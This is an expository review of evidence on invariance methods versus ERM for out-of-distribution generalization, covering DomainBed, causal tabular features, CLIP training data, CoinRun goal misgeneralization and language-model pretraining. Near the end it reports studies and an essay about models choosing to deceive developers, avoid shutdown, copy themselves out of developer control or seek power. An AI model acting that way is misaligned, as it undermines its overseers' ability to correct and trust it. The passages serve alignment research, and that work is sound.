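Most DomainBed datasets don't contain the problem that IRM was designed to solve, so failing to beat ERM on the benchmark is weaker evidence against invariance penalties than it first appears. *OoD-Bench* (2021) separates diversity shift from correlation shift. As *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) defines them, diversity shift occurs when the same process produces the data but the test data comes from a part of the input space that was missing from training, and correlation shift occurs when a spurious correlation in the training data weakens or reverses.

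A model trained only on photographs and sketches faces diversity shift when it has to recognize cartoon dogs. In PACS, a picture's style is only weakly related to whether it shows a dog or a guitar, so ERM gains little by using style to predict the class, and IRM's penalty has little to remove. The model may still fail on cartoons because it has never learned how they represent a dog. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, the test colours all appear in training, and only the relationship between colour and label changes.

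Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to their labels. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark with controlled spurious correlations, also says that DomainBed doesn't focus on such correlations, apart from Colored MNIST. *OoD-Bench* found that most existing datasets contain mainly one of two kinds of shift and that most algorithms don't do equally well on both. An average over DomainBed therefore gives Colored MNIST, the only dataset with a reversed correlation, the same weight as each of the other six.

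Results are somewhat more favourable on benchmarks with reversed correlations. In the clinical study, some methods beat ERM, but the improvements were limited and became significant only when the spurious correlation was extreme. In those cases, ERM relied completely on the correlation and did worse than chance in the test environment. The specialized methods still performed far worse than an ordinary model trained on data without the artificial correlation, so a large gain over ERM can be mainly a result of ERM's poor performance.

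Results also depend on which environments are in the training set. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. When the new environment had the same relationship between colour and label as most of the training data, the baseline methods still did much worse in the environment where that relationship was reversed than in the others. Most of that gap disappeared when the relationship was also reversed in the new environment. A benchmark that trains on an environment similar to the held-out one therefore can't test whether a method would generalise without it.

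Pretraining may also partly explain ERM's good scores. DomainBed's ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet, and with ERM it reached 97.8% on PACS photographs but only 78.0% on cartoons and 79.1% on sketches. Pretraining on larger collections makes it even harder to tell which test styles are new to a model. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) split DomainBed's test images by how well pretraining had captured them. Every method they tested performed poorly on the poorly captured images.

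Nearly all these comparisons assume that the model has no information about which environment an input comes from. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes a setting in which the right answer for the same input differs between environments, and the model has information about the environment when it makes a prediction. Pooled ERM is provably not the best choice in that setting, and a model that adapts to the environment does better. This result supports using environment information, but not a single invariant predictor.

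### Judging a claimed gain

A reader can check most claims of an improvement over ERM with a few questions:

- **Which data chose the settings?** This includes the penalty weight and the point at which training stopped. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) saved 51 versions of the network in each of 540 runs, which gives an idea of how much choice a researcher has even after fixing everything else.
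- **When did the researchers fix the rule for choosing?** The same study developed part of its rule on PACS and kept it unchanged for two other datasets. It labels as exploratory the comparisons that depended on a part not fixed in advance.
- **Did ERM get the same treatment?** The researchers should have run it themselves, with the same network, augmentation and search budget, and it should have had access to any shifted data that the new method used.
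- **Does one dataset supply the gain?** If so, check whether it is the one with a reversed correlation, and whether the intended use involves that kind of shift.
- **Is the gain larger than the variation between runs and between hidden environments?** Many random seeds on four datasets still give only four datasets.
- **Does the gain remain when the whole network is trained, and on images unlike those used in pretraining?** A method may be making up for a frozen network, or relying on features that pretraining supplied.

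## Measurements of what invariance costs in accuracy

An invariance method can do worse than ERM even when it works as intended. A feature whose relation to the label varies may still be a good predictor in most environments, and a model that discards it loses accuracy wherever the relation holds. In Colored MNIST, a model that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. At that ceiling, it is 15 and 5 points less accurate than a model that follows colour in the two training environments, and 65 points more accurate in the test environment.

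Shape is the better choice in any new environment where colour matches the label less than 75% of the time, even if the correlation between colour and label does not reverse. But if the match only falls from 85% to 78%, predicting from colour is still more accurate, even though colour is spurious by definition. Whether invariance helps in practice depends on how often real shifts make the spurious feature less accurate than the invariant one.

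### Causal features on sixteen real tasks

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested this on 16 prediction tasks using tables of data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They chose causes of the target by hand, since these should be invariant features. Using published research and their own judgement, they sorted the features of each task into overlapping sets:

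- Causal features almost certainly influence the target, and the target is unlikely to influence them.
- The arguably causal set adds features that may influence the target, including ones that the target may influence in return.
- Anti-causal features are effects of the target. Only five tasks had any.

In one task, the model predicts whether someone has a high income, and New England is the new domain. Of the 23 features, only age, gender, race and place of birth count as causal. Education and occupation are only arguably causal, because people need money to pay for college and may choose their work according to their other income. Medicaid coverage is anti-causal, since a low income qualifies people for it.

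For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, including tree ensembles and neural networks. They gave each method 50 tuning trials and chose the settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models.

| Result | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| All features gave the best accuracy in both the training and new domains, within error bars | 16 of 16 |
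| The arguably causal set did at least as well as the causal set in both, within error bars | 16 of 16 |
| Models using causal features mostly just predicted the commonest label | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy dropped significantly less in the new domain with all features than with causal features | 7 of 16 |
| The drop was indistinguishable between all features and the arguably causal set | 15 of 16 |

The last two rows matter most for invariance. A model with fewer features will usually be less accurate, but if its features are stable, it should lose less accuracy when the domain changes. Models using the causal features lost less than models using the full set only when predicting deaths in hospital, and only because they predicted the most common label.

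Some of the accuracy gap arises because the causal sets contain so little information. In the hospital task, the causal set has 5 of the 7,491 features. The arguably causal set has 1,445, which makes the comparison less lopsided, but it did not beat the full set either.

By themselves, effects of the target predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. In the unemployment task, for example, one effect is the number of weeks a person worked in the past year. Losing a job also reduces that number for people without a high school diploma, who make up the new domain in that task.

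Eight tasks had at least two training domains with enough data for methods such as IRM and V-REx. None of the five causal methods tested did better than a standard model trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified any causes in only one of the six tasks for which Nastl and Hardt report its results.

They also tried 500 random subsets of features per task, in case they had put some features in the wrong set. The only subsets that significantly beat the full set were a few in a task about whether students answer questions correctly, where the domains are schools. All of these left out the skill that the question tests, so the harmful feature was almost certainly a cause of the answer.

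### Whether the causal features were invariant

The theory behind causal prediction concerns the worst case. If $f_\theta$ is a predictor with parameters $\theta$ and $\ell$ is the loss, the causal parameters satisfy

$$\theta_{\text{causal}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q}\ \mathbb E_Q\bigl[\ell(Y,f_\theta(X))\bigr],$$

where $Q$ ranges over every distribution that someone could produce by intervening on the features, however strongly. This assumes that the features include all the direct causes of $Y$ and that the way those causes produce $Y$ doesn't change. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory and argue that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in tables like theirs.

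Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, checked this for three of the tasks with the largest accuracy gaps by looking at concept shift, a change in a feature's relation to the target between domains. Many supposedly causal features, including race and place of birth in the income task, had the largest shifts, while many non-causal features hardly shifted. Either Nastl and Hardt had misclassified some features, or unmeasured variables also influenced the target.

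This makes the 16 tasks weaker evidence against invariance, because a model restricted to unstable causes is not an invariant model. The tasks are still evidence against the practical advice to use causal features, because experts with access to the literature picked these features and the features still shifted. A developer also can't check whether a relation holds in a new domain without labels from that domain.

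Machlanski and colleagues then simulated a case where the stable feature should win:

$$y=ax+s\,b^\top r+\text{noise}.$$

The relation between $x$ and $y$ is fixed, while $s$ controls the relation between the features $r$ and $y$. Among linear models trained with $s=1$, those using all the features did better when $s$ stayed at 1 in the test, and those using $x$ alone did better when $s$ became $-1$.

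A reversal is more than the example needs. Suppose the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 1. The model with all features then has a mean squared error of $1+(1-s)^2\|b\|^2$, and the model with $x$ alone has $1+s^2\|b\|^2$. The two are equal at $s=\tfrac12$, so dropping $r$ pays once its relation to the target has lost more than half its strength. (The equation makes $r$ look like a cause of $y$ as well, so the experiment really compares stable features with unstable ones.)

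### How much target data settles the choice

A developer who doesn't know the size of the shift could use a few labelled examples from the target to decide whether to rely on invariance. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) works out how many examples this takes for linear regression when source data is plentiful.

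They illustrate the problem with a simplified model of skin cancer that has two causes, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two symptoms, $X_3$ and $X_4$:

$$Y=X_1+X_2+U_Y,\qquad X_3=Y+U_3,\qquad X_4=Y+U_4 .$$

Each noise term $U$ has variance 1. In the target population, both causes and the first symptom shift upward by $t$, while the second symptom keeps its relation to $Y$. The model with all four features averages three estimates of $Y$, which are $X_1+X_2$, $X_3$ and $X_4$. The shifts in the causes don't bias the prediction, because $Y$ moves with them. But $X_3$ is now too high by $t$, so the prediction is too high by $t/3$ on average, and the mean squared error rises from $1/3$ to $1/3+t^2/9$.

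| Shift $t$ | All features | Causes and stable symptom | Causes only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 3.11 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Dropping the unstable symptom helps once $t$ exceeds $\sqrt{3/2}$, about 1.22. Dropping both symptoms helps only when $t$ exceeds 2.45, and is never the best option. Invariance doesn't require a model to ignore every effect of the target, so a comparison that uses only the target's causes can overstate the accuracy lost to invariance.

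Kostin and colleagues consider two candidate models whose target errors differ by $\Delta$. They prove that, under some conditions, on the order of $1/\Delta$ labelled target examples are enough to get the better model's performance. They also prove that with far fewer examples, no algorithm can reliably avoid an excess error on the order of $\Delta$. In the skin cancer example, $1/\Delta$ is about 1.2 when $t=3$ and about 47 when $t=1.3$, leaving out constants. Near the break-even point, choosing correctly takes many labels, but a wrong choice adds little error.

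Their algorithm splits the target data into halves and works as follows:

1. Train one candidate model on the source data for each plausible set of features.
2. Fit another model on the first half of the target data alone. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ too much from it, and if none remain, return this target-only model.
3. Combine the remaining candidates into an average using the second half of the target data. Discard candidates too far from the average, and repeat until the set stops shrinking or becomes empty. In the first case, return the average. In the second, return the candidate from the last set that was closest to it.

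The second step protects against doing much worse than if the source data were ignored. The third needs fewer target examples than choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the target sample, for which the standard guarantee needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ examples. The proof also requires a minimum number of target examples that grows slightly faster than the number of features, so the guarantee can still require many labels when there are thousands of features.

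In simulations of the skin cancer example, the algorithm relied on all four features when the shift was small and switched to the invariant model when it was large. At medium shifts with four target examples, it did worse than the invariant model, and more candidates made it worse still. Most of this problem went away with eight examples. At large shifts, it found the invariant model even when choosing among all 16 subsets of the features, which can be listed without causal knowledge. Knowing the causal structure helped mainly at medium shifts.

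The example also has a case where comparing training populations fails. Suppose two source populations differ only in $X_1$. Every set of features that includes $X_1$ then passes the test for invariance, so invariant causal prediction returns $X_1$ alone. The error of this method grows without limit as $t$ increases, because $X_2$ also shifts in the target. Kostin and colleagues say that IRM, V-REx and group DRO all give the same model as ERM here, so their error is also unbounded. Nothing in the source data shows that $X_3$ will shift. A few target labels would reveal the shift if it were large.

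The first test on real data was to predict a light sensor's reading in a laboratory device where the experimenters control the causes. With a strong shift in the target, the ordinary source model had the highest error, and invariant causal prediction did better. The new algorithm had low error with only a few target labels. In the second test, on gene activity, invariant causal prediction accepted no set of features, so the new algorithm had to start from all 512 subsets. Both tests set two of the algorithm's constants by a practical rule that may not satisfy the theorem's conditions, so they show that the approach can work but don't confirm the guarantee.

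### Ways to give up less accuracy

Partial invariance reduces a model's reliance on an unstable feature without removing it. This makes sense when developers can bound the shift. In the skin cancer example, suppose a model gives $X_3$ half its usual weight and divides the rest equally between the other two estimates. Its error is then $0.375+t^2/36$. At $t=1.22$, keeping and dropping $X_3$ both give an error of 0.50, while halving its weight gives 0.42. Halving has the lowest error of the three options for shifts between about 0.71 and 2.12.

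The compromise has no upper limit on its error, so it protects only against shifts of roughly the expected size. Anchor regression, which Kostin and colleagues place in this family, has a setting for how strong a shift to guard against. On the light sensor, where the shift was large, anchor regression did better than the ordinary source model but worse than invariant causal prediction.

#### Invariance within groups of domains

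*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* relaxes a different part of the requirement, namely that a feature must be stable across every training domain. Its analysis considers a representation $Z$ chosen to maximize

$$I(Z;Y)-\lambda\sum_{i<j} I\bigl(Z;D\mid Y,\ D\in\{i,j\}\bigr).$$

The first term is the information that $Z$ carries about the label. The second penalizes information in $Z$ about which domain $D$ an example came from once the label is known. It counts every pair of domains, so going from three domains to ten raises the number of pairs from 3 to 45. Each new pair can only add to the penalty, so the best achievable value can't rise as domains are added. If the representation must satisfy every constraint exactly, the label information it keeps can't rise either.

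This doesn't show that accuracy on new domains must fall. In Colored MNIST, dropping colour removes exactly the information that misleads the model in the test. But in an experiment with a fixed training budget, accuracy rose and then fell as the researchers added source domains. That pattern fits the argument, but a fixed budget may also mean less training on each domain.

The proposed method has several small networks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each one contributes for each input. The training loss aligns each expert's features mainly across the domains that the router sends to it. Suppose brightness indicates tumour at every hospital with one brand of scanner but not elsewhere. An expert for that brand could use brightness, whereas a model invariant across all hospitals would have to discard it.

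The router has to classify the kind of hospital from the image. This seems plausible for hospital slides but not for Colored MNIST, where a single image contains almost no information about its environment. EVIL would face the same obstacle.

#### A biomedical argument against using stable features alone

In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) studied segmentation, the task of outlining organs and other structures in three-dimensional scans. They used anatomix, a network pretrained on synthetic images, which produces features that change little between scanners and types of scan. Training on those features alone did no better than training on the raw images with heavy augmentation.

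They also prove that stable features have a performance ceiling. If $X_s$ is stable and $X_u$ is unstable but carries extra information about the label, then in every environment $e$

$$H_e(Y\mid X_s,X_u)<H(Y\mid X_s),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty left about the label. In Colored MNIST, shape leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Shape and colour together leave 0.40 bits where colour is right 90% of the time, and also 0.40 bits in the test environment, where colour is wrong 90% of the time.

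The second figure shows a limit of the argument. A model could use colour in the test environment only if it reversed the association between colour and label found in training, and that model would fail in training. The inequality compares the stable predictor with a separate best predictor for each environment, and no single fixed model can be the best predictor in all of them. Diaz and colleagues conclude that adding the unstable input improves performance in any given environment, but this doesn't follow for a model trained only on the source.

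MaskGen, the method from Diaz and colleagues, gives the network both the raw scan and the stable features, and hides random parts of this input during training. The network sometimes has to predict without the raw scan, so it can't depend on it entirely. They prove, under several conditions, that training can't settle on a model that ignores the stable features. But a flexible network could learn to use the stable features when the scan is hidden and still rely on the scan when it gets both, as it does in the test. Diaz and colleagues report strong gains across several kinds of clinical shift, so this may not be a common problem in practice.

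MaskGen uses no environment labels and no target data. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem for pooled data, because the pretrained network supplies outside information about which features are stable.

For the older methods in their comparison, the benefit depended heavily on the shift. One of them, GIN+IPA, trains on randomly distorted copies of the scans. For prostate scans from new sites, its average overlap with the correct outline was 84.1 out of 100, compared with 83.0 for ERM. In a dataset where the phase of the scan changed, it scored 50.3 and ERM scored 25.3.

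### Three versions of the performance objection

People who say that invariance doesn't improve performance may mean that the penalty gives no improvement over ERM trained on the same varied data. This is roughly true of IRM on average across DomainBed and in the eight tabular tasks with several training domains, but it is false on Colored MNIST if developers choose the penalty weight well. Where the penalty doesn't help, the training environments may be the reason. In a third experiment by Kostin and colleagues, which used photographs from the light device, IRM, group DRO and ERM produced very similar models, and all had high error in the target environment. The researchers attribute this partly to too little diversity among the training environments.

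Invariance usually lowers average accuracy within the training environments, but its effect on the average over future environments depends on how common harmful shifts are. Suppose colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in ordinary environments and 10% of the time in reversed ones, and that a fraction $p$ of future environments are reversed. A classifier that uses colour then has an average accuracy of $85-75p$ per cent, compared with 75% for one that uses shape. The shape classifier has the higher average only if more than about 13% of future environments are reversed.

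The third version, that invariance lowers accuracy on new domains, is the most serious because those are the domains invariance is meant for. Nastl and Hardt's results support it for hand-picked causes under the shifts in their data. It is not true in general, since IRM greatly outperformed ERM in the original Colored MNIST experiment. In the skin cancer example, invariance can raise or lower accuracy within the same model, depending on which side of 1.22 $t$ falls on.

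None of these three claims is an argument against collecting varied training data. Nastl and Hardt trained the models with all features and the models with causal features on the same domains, so their experiments can't show how well the better-performing models would have done with data from fewer domains.

### When the insurance pays

Defenders of invariance can reply that it protects against the worst case in exchange for lower accuracy under mild shifts. In Colored MNIST, it lowers accuracy by 10 points in an ordinary environment and raises it by 65 points in a reversed one. A developer might reasonably accept this tradeoff even if reversals are much rarer than 13%, the break-even rate for average accuracy, when a failure would do far more harm than a few extra errors elsewhere.

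Discarding a feature improves accuracy in a new domain only if the feature's relation to the label weakens enough there to outweigh the information it carried. The retained features also have to stay stable, which the causal features in the income task did not. If only the frequency of the features changes, and the relation between all the features and the label stays the same, the best predictor in one domain is also the best in the others, so a model close to it has little to gain from dropping anything. Nastl and Hardt suggest a similar explanation for their results. They state it for any positive reweighting of the data, but it requires the weights to depend only on the features. The environments in Colored MNIST are also positive reweightings of one another, but the best classifier differs between them.

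They also point to two medical cases where causal methods might help. In one, researchers trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002, and the models performed much worse when the record system changed in 2008. Models remained surprisingly accurate if experts had grouped their inputs into clinical concepts, such as all measurements of the same bodily quantity. The invariance came from the experts' knowledge of what the measurements meant.

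The other case is a model for deciding which pneumonia patients doctors can safely treat at home. Patients with asthma had a lower death rate than other patients because hospitals had a policy of sending them to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern would recommend home treatment for patients who had survived because of intensive care. The training data came from 78 hospitals in 23 US states, but if all of them followed the policy, asthma would look like an invariant sign of low risk. An invariance penalty would then keep the feature and would not protect against the shift that mattered, from treating patients with asthma in intensive care to treating them at home.

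## Evidence from very broad training sets

The pneumonia records came from 78 hospitals, but that variety couldn't help if every hospital treated asthma patients the same way. One remedy is to collect far more varied data, as developers of large models already do by training on material from across the web. These models often do well on tests that earlier models failed. They may have learned features that work in new domains, or their training data may have included those domains.

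The best-studied case is CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on images with their captions. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the best-fitting description from a list. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs lose much of their accuracy on sketches and paintings, but CLIP does unusually well on them. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this was because CLIP had seen sketches and paintings in training.

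### Separating photographs from drawings

OpenAI did not publish CLIP's original training images, so the researchers trained their own CLIP models on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. Removing near-duplicates left about 200 million. They then separated the images by style:

1. They labelled 19,000 random images by hand. "Natural" images keep fine texture, as photographs do. "Renditions", such as sketches, paintings and clip art, have flat or simplified texture. Collages, images of text and other unclear cases are "ambiguous".
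2. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and set strict confidence thresholds. In a validation sample, 98% of the images that each classifier accepted were right.
3. They ran the classifiers on the whole collection. This gave LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. Nearly two-thirds of the collection went into neither.
4. They cleaned the standard test sets in the same way. By their hand labels, about 10% of the images in one set of "paintings" were natural.

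An earlier study by some of the same researchers removed training images that closely resembled test images, and CLIP still did well on sketches. According to the new classifiers, that pruned training set still contained around 11 million renditions, so it still included images from the test domain.

### How far accuracy fell

The researchers trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural, on versions of it in which renditions replaced some of the natural images, and on a random sample of LAION. Each training set had about 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on five cleaned natural test sets and seven cleaned rendition test sets.

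| Training images | Share of renditions | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural only | About 0% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 23% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 28% | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | Estimated 8% to 14% | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained with them, but almost equally accurate on natural images. On most rendition tests, the natural-only models stayed at about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on equally large random samples, even as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images.

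The model learned something about drawings from photographs, since guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. But its accuracy of 17.8% may slightly overstate how much. If 2% of LAION-Natural is misclassified, as in the validation sample, it contains about 1.1 million images that are not clearly natural. The researchers also did not control which objects appear in each collection, so the renditions could have helped partly by showing more of the tested objects. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because accuracy on natural images did not rise when they added renditions.

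Most of the benefit came from a modest share of renditions. Raising the share from 23% to 28% added only 1.3 points, and the random sample did almost as well with an estimated 8% to 14%. That estimate may be low, because about 26% of the hand-labelled images were renditions. The sample also contained many ambiguous images, some with features of both styles.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also varied the proportions at several dataset sizes to find the mixture that best balanced performance on the two kinds of test. The paper's text gives a range from one rendition for every three natural images to equal numbers, but the caption of the corresponding plot gives a range from equal numbers to three renditions for every natural image. Only an equal mixture falls in both ranges. In another experiment, they added renditions to fixed sets of natural images. Models that started with more natural images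 needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions, so the two kinds of data complement each other.

None of these models were trained with environment labels or an invariance penalty. They benefited from the renditions through ordinary CLIP training, but the renditions were captioned images from the same broad domain as the test, which makes them close to labelled target data.

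### Whether other styles can stand in for the missing one

Removing every rendition from the training data also removes the styles most similar to the test images. A model that has seen paintings and clip art might do better on sketches even if it has never seen a sketch. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by training CLIP on smaller datasets of similar size with different mixtures of styles. All the models in the table were tested on the same sketches of a fixed group of objects.

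| Training images | Accuracy on test sketches |
| --- | --- |
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and four other styles, no added sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other objects on the answer list | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects not on the answer list | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

Varied training data without sketches closed about 43% of the gap between the first and last rows. This is evidence that a model trained in the ordinary way can generalize to an unseen style if its training data includes related styles.

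Adding some sketches could make the result slightly worse. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model learned a new shortcut, which was to assume that a sketch always shows an object it has already seen sketched. Using sketches of objects that were not possible answers removed this shortcut and raised accuracy by almost 9 points. Data from the target domain can therefore introduce a spurious feature if it covers only some of the possible answers.

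The method failed on Quickdraw, a collection of rough doodles. A model trained on all the other styles plus doodles of some objects recognized 50.7% of doodles of those objects but only 1.7% of doodles of other objects. It also shared less of its internal circuitry between doodles and other styles. Variety helps when the new domain has enough in common with the training domains, which agrees with the proofs that training environments need to cover the relevant kinds of change.

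### The coin at the end of the level

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, has a similar problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it has to pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, and in training it was always at the right end of the level.

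When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and went to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal. In a further test, they made the end wall passable. The agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

A program generated the training levels with widely varying layouts and obstacles, but the relationship that mattered, between the coin and the end of the level, stayed fixed. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and larger shares improved it further.

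A small share isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, placing the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. The agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, point out that the CoinRun experiment didn't try any nonzero share below 2%. In their own mazes, they varied the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. Ordinary training needed about 1% of such levels in one game and about 10% in the other two.

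They also prove that rare levels can fail to correct an agent. Suppose the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of levels separates the two goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most $\alpha$ on average, because it does as well as possible on all the other levels. If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable average reward and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, it can therefore produce this agent.

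Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret. For an agent with policy $\pi$ (its rule for choosing actions) in level $\theta$, the regret is

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V$ is the expected reward. Regret is high where another policy could do much better, as in a maze where the agent walks past the cheese. Training on high-regret levels makes rare but informative levels more common, much as JTT gives extra weight to examples that a first model gets wrong.

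In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The best version worked in every game at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%, but it used the exact maximum reward for each level, which is rarely available. In the most complex game, one version that estimated this maximum did worse than ordinary training. If the original levels include no distinguishing ones, the method must be able to create some and needs a correct reward signal in them.

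These results don't carry over directly to Colored MNIST. Going to the coin is the best policy in every CoinRun level, so each varied level is evidence against simply moving right. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the pooled training labels better than shape does, and reversing 2% of the examples would barely change that. The best classifier would follow shape only if reversed examples made up more than about 13% of the training data, the same break-even share as for future environments. Exposure to broader data can replace an invariance objective when the invariant feature is also the best predictor of that data.

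### Language models with known training data

Developers rarely disclose exactly what their language models were trained on, so some researchers train their own. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models on computer-generated arithmetic problems. The same calculation could appear in different contexts, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school.

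The pretraining data included one context in problems of up to 20 operations and the other only in two-operation problems, whose share the researchers varied. Reinforcement learning then used both contexts equally, with problems of up to 20 operations. When the second context made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer their skills to it. At 1%, they transferred them even to the hardest problems.

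Half the problems in the later stage came from the second context, so lack of exposure at that stage can't explain the failure. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers that a model sometimes produces. The 1% threshold is still about 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), since the models saw 10 billion in pretraining.

In a separate experiment, models pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations almost never solved problems with 15 to 20, even in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved their results on those harder problems. Here, data between the pretraining range and the target range helped, even though neither training stage included problems from the target range.

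*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports a more negative result, also from models trained from scratch. The models' step-by-step reasoning broke down when the task, length or format differed from the training data. Both studies used artificial problems, so their results are better evidence of what can happen than of how much exposure a large commercial model needs.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied a larger model and a question closer to AI safety. They trained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in their training text about AI systems. They gave each version scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. They had generated thousands of training documents about AIs in situations similar to some of these scenarios, but none for the rest,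 which came from textbook chapters. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added documents on misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added documents on well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

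The drop from 40% to 6% shows that the added documents affected more than the questions they matched. However, the same language model wrote both sets of questions, and both cover AI safety risks in the same two-answer format, so the shift between them is modest. Guessing would give 50%, so 45% and 51% are hard to interpret as strong tendencies. The test also measures which answer a model selects, not what it would do with real tools.

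The effect persisted after later training. When all versions had received the same fine-tuning and a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 9% for the version trained with documents on well-behaved AIs and 34% for the version trained on ordinary web text. Removing discussion of AI also helped, so whether broader data helps depends on which examples it adds.

### The argument for broader alignment training

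*Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay that reports no experiments of its own, argues that developers should train models on the high-stakes decisions they worry about. For example, they could train a model on what to do when a user gives it a convincing reason to copy itself out of its developer's control, or when it encounters an argument that its real goal differs from its instructions. The essay also recommends varying the context, length and details of these scenarios so that the model learns what matters in the decision.

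It illustrates the idea with a network that learns to recognize forks. If the training forks have three or five tines, a fork with four lies between familiar examples, while a fork with two or six lies outside their range on one important dimension, the number of tines, even if everything else about it is familiar. Training a chatbot and then relying on it to make decisions about running the world would be a much larger step beyond the training data.

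The CoinRun experiment supports varying the decisions as well as the contexts, since training on thousands of different layouts did not help while the coin stayed in one place. Tice and colleagues provide some direct evidence that examples of good decisions can carry over to similar questions. Neither experiment tests a highly capable system that reasons about its own goals.

According to the essay, the approach could backfire in such a system. If most of the system's training rewarded seeking power, a final stage that taught it to say "I would never seek power" would conflict with what it had already learned. A strong reasoner might notice the conflict and reject the final lesson. This argument also has no experiment behind it, and the essay calls for empirical work on how models reason about their goals.

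### When the training data is unknown

Mayilvahanan and colleagues could test the effect of renditions because LAION is public. Their natural-only model and the model trained with 13 million renditions differ by less than one point on natural images and by 23 points on renditions. The second model had trained on the styles in the rendition test, but someone who saw only the scores could mistake its advantage for better generalization to unseen styles. That mistake would matter as soon as users gave the model a style missing from its training data.

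Language models raise the same difficulty. Zhang, Neubig and Yue note that researchers can't determine which skills a model had before later training if they don't know what is in its pretraining corpus. In their experiment, the result depended on whether a context made up 0.1% or 1% of pretraining, a difference that outsiders could not detect in an undisclosed corpus. So even if a fine-tuning set has no examples from a domain, the model may have seen that domain in pretraining.

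Models sometimes show signs of having been exposed to benchmark data. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found that mentioning a benchmark's name significantly raised their accuracy. The paper suggests that the models had learned patterns from the benchmark's public training data and from leaked test examples. The result is a reason to suspect exposure, but it doesn't show how many of the test items a given model has seen.

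New test items aren't necessarily out of distribution. A sketch drawn after training ended can't be a copy of a training image, but the model may have been trained on millions of other sketches. To establish that a test is out of distribution, researchers need access to the training data, or a trustworthy account of it, so they can check whether it contained the test's domain.

If an invariance method starts from a pretrained network that has seen sketches, its success on sketches also doesn't show that it can work without target data. This problem is probably small for DomainBed's original results, which used a network pretrained on ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimated that only about 1% of ImageNet's training images are renditions, and networks trained on a filtered version with only natural images did about as well on renditions as networks trained on ordinary ImageNet samples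 of similar size. Results from methods that start from CLIP need more caution, because a web-scale training set can contain millions of images in the style that the benchmark treats as new.

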